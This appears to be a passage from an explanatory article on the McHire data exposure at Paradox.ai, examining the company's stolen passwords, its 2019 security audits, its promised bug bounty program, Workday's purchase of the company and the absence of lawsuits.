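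The article undermines the idea that the password "123456" was left over from a time when security was laxer. In the summer of 2025, a person with administrator access still had reused work passwords on a personal device, about six months after malware had compromised a colleague in much the same way. Clients who were reassured by the July statement had reason to ask about Paradox.ai's security beyond the one forgotten account.

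If Paradox.ai learned of the infection shortly after the end of June, it probably knew by 9 July, when it published a statement meant to give clients "more information" about its security. The company did not mention the stolen passwords in that statement, and the public learned of the theft from Krebs. Paradox.ai may have warned the affected clients privately, and it may have considered the theft a separate matter that it had already dealt with.

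### The audits of 2019

The thefts also made the company's security certificates look less reassuring. On 19 February 2019, the company announced that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II (Paradox, 2019). Until the researchers used the test account, nobody had used it since that year.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that an organisation has a working system for identifying its risks, choosing safeguards and reviewing them. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent assessor examines a company's safeguards against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type II" audit examines both the design of the safeguards and how they worked over a period.

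Neither audit is designed to find software flaws. Auditors usually test a sample of accounts from records the company supplies, so the sample can't include an account missing from those records. A company can therefore pass honestly with a forgotten login in its system. The certificates are decent evidence that Paradox.ai had password rules and generally followed them, but weak evidence that it applied them to every account.

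Paradox.ai said it had held contractors to lower standards in 2019. A reader of Krebs's article called this explanation "very weak to say the least", arguing that a company should check contractors' work before passing it to customers, and that password rules should be among the first things it checks. The 2019 announcement promised clients "enterprise-grade security" and made no exception for contractors. In it, Marc Chesley, then chief operating officer, said that companies storing data in the cloud remain responsible for the security of their own applications.

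The explanation also covers only the first year of six. Companies normally renew a SOC 2 report every year, and an ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years with regular checks in between. If Paradox.ai kept both current, auditors returned several times while the account sat unused. The company told Krebs that it had updated its password requirements more than once since 2019, and each update was another chance to find accounts that fell short. Paradox.ai still advertises independent certification on its security page and repeats Chesley's argument there in nearly the same words. Outsiders can't easily check what the audits covered, because companies tend to share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

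### The security contact and the bug bounty

Paradox.ai had written in July only that "we are launching" the security contact and the bug bounty program, so it was unclear whether either was already running.

Some outlets assumed that the bug bounty program had already launched. Enterprise Security Tech wrote that Paradox.ai "launched a bug bounty program", and Analytics Insight's *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes 64 Million Applicants in Major Data Breach* used almost the same words. App Developer Magazine's *McDonalds AI Hiring Bot Breach* kept closer to the company's statement, reporting that Paradox.ai "is launching" the program and had already introduced clearer channels for security reports.

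Later in 2025, by contrast, Communications of the ACM wrote that "No such initiatives have been announced or are underway." It was wrong to say that none had been announced, since the July statement was itself an announcement. The sentence that the magazine quotes from that statement also gave an email address for the security team, but "[sic]" appears in place of the address in the magazine's version.

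Paradox.ai published a contact on its own blog on the same day it promised one. This took little effort, and a researcher who finds the post no longer has to email strangers, as Carroll and Curry did. The contact is only an address, though. The text of the company's security page covers certifications, European data protection law and the reliability of the service, but has no rules for people who report flaws. Researchers can't learn from it which systems they may test, how soon to expect an answer, or whether the company would refrain from legal action against someone who looked in good faith. A careful researcher would want those rules before looking for flaws, although the address is enough for someone who has already found one by chance.

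There is no public sign that the bounty program ever opened. The text of the security page does not mention one, and a web search found no page for it elsewhere. Paradox.ai may not have dropped the idea, since companies often begin with a private program, in which a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd invites a small group of researchers without advertising the rules or rewards. Such a program could well have found the flaw in McHire's API that the company's own penetration tests missed, but it would have offered nothing to Carroll and Curry, who examined McHire without an invitation.

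The reports written in the past tense are therefore based only on a promise, and the magazine's flat denial may have been correct when it was published, at least about the bounty. Paradox.ai could have settled the question, but it gave the magazine no comment beyond its July statement.

### The sale to Workday

On 21 August, six weeks after the statement, Workday (2025), which makes software for managing staff and finances, announced that it had agreed to buy Paradox.ai. ITPro's *Workday snaps up AI-powered conversation recruitment platform, Paradox* noted that the companies had not disclosed the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether the events of July lowered it. Workday (2025) completed the purchase on 1 October.

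The August announcement, published less than two months after the researchers' report, does not mention McHire or the flaw. It quotes the head of human resources at Chipotle, another restaurant chain and a large client, who credited Paradox.ai with cutting the time needed to hire someone from 12 days to 4.

Workday's announcement also put the total of Paradox.ai's "AI-assisted candidate conversations", across all its clients, at more than 189 million. The disputed figure of about 64 million chat interaction records in McHire would be roughly a third of that. This share is plausible for a chain the size of McDonald's, and it fits Paradox.ai's view that the records were chats rather than finished applications. The comparison is loose, because Workday does not define a conversation and Paradox.ai may count conversations and records differently. It also does not show how many people the records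 covered.

The sale's practical importance for applicants depends on whether Workday's security rules now apply to Paradox.ai's products. Workday is much larger and has more elaborate checks. According to its page *How we protect your data*, an outside firm tests Workday's web and mobile application for vulnerabilities before each major release. But the page does not mention Paradox.ai's products or give outside researchers a way to report a flaw.

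Workday's *Security and Compliance Center*, a site where customers can review the company's security, states that Workday has "a bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure program". A disclosure program, unlike a bug bounty, may pay nothing. The site does not specify which of the two Workday runs or which products it covers, and searches found no public rules that do. Someone who found another flaw in McHire today could write to Paradox.ai's address but could not be sure whether Workday's program applied.

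It is also unclear which audits cover Paradox. Workday's *Our compliance programme* lists the products that its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits cover. Both lists include HiredScore, Workday's other AI recruiting product, but not Paradox. The page also lists a separate ISO 27001 certificate for one product, VNDLY, but not for Paradox. Paradox.ai may have kept its own certificates, as its security page suggests.

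In January 2026, Workday began selling Paradox.ai's full hiring system, which lets people search for jobs, apply, interview and complete their paperwork by text message (Workday, 2026). The announcement lists 7-Eleven, Ace Hardware and Valvoline among the users and does not mention security. Because the system also sends out job offers and documents for new staff, it is likely to hold more sensitive material than the names and phone numbers that the researchers saw. A missing authorisation check in it could therefore do more harm than the one in McHire.

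### Lawsuits, regulators and notices to applicants

One web search and one news search found no lawsuit over McHire, although large data exposures in the United States often lead to class actions within weeks. The AI Incident Database lists no legal action either, but its entry draws on only two reports and may be out of date. If no one has sued, that would not be surprising, because the only people whose details are known to have been accessed are the five whose records Carroll and Curry downloaded.

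McDonald's also faces a competition lawsuit that is unrelated to applicants' records. *McDonald's Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over AI-Powered Menu Pricing* (Giacomazzo, 2026) describes a proposed class action, filed in federal court in Chicago, that accuses the company of using AI and private sales data from about 14,000 restaurants to coordinate menu prices. McDonald's replies that its franchisees set their own prices.

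Inquiries by regulators and notices to applicants are harder to rule out, because a regulator can question a company for months without announcing it, and a letter to five people may never be reported in the press.
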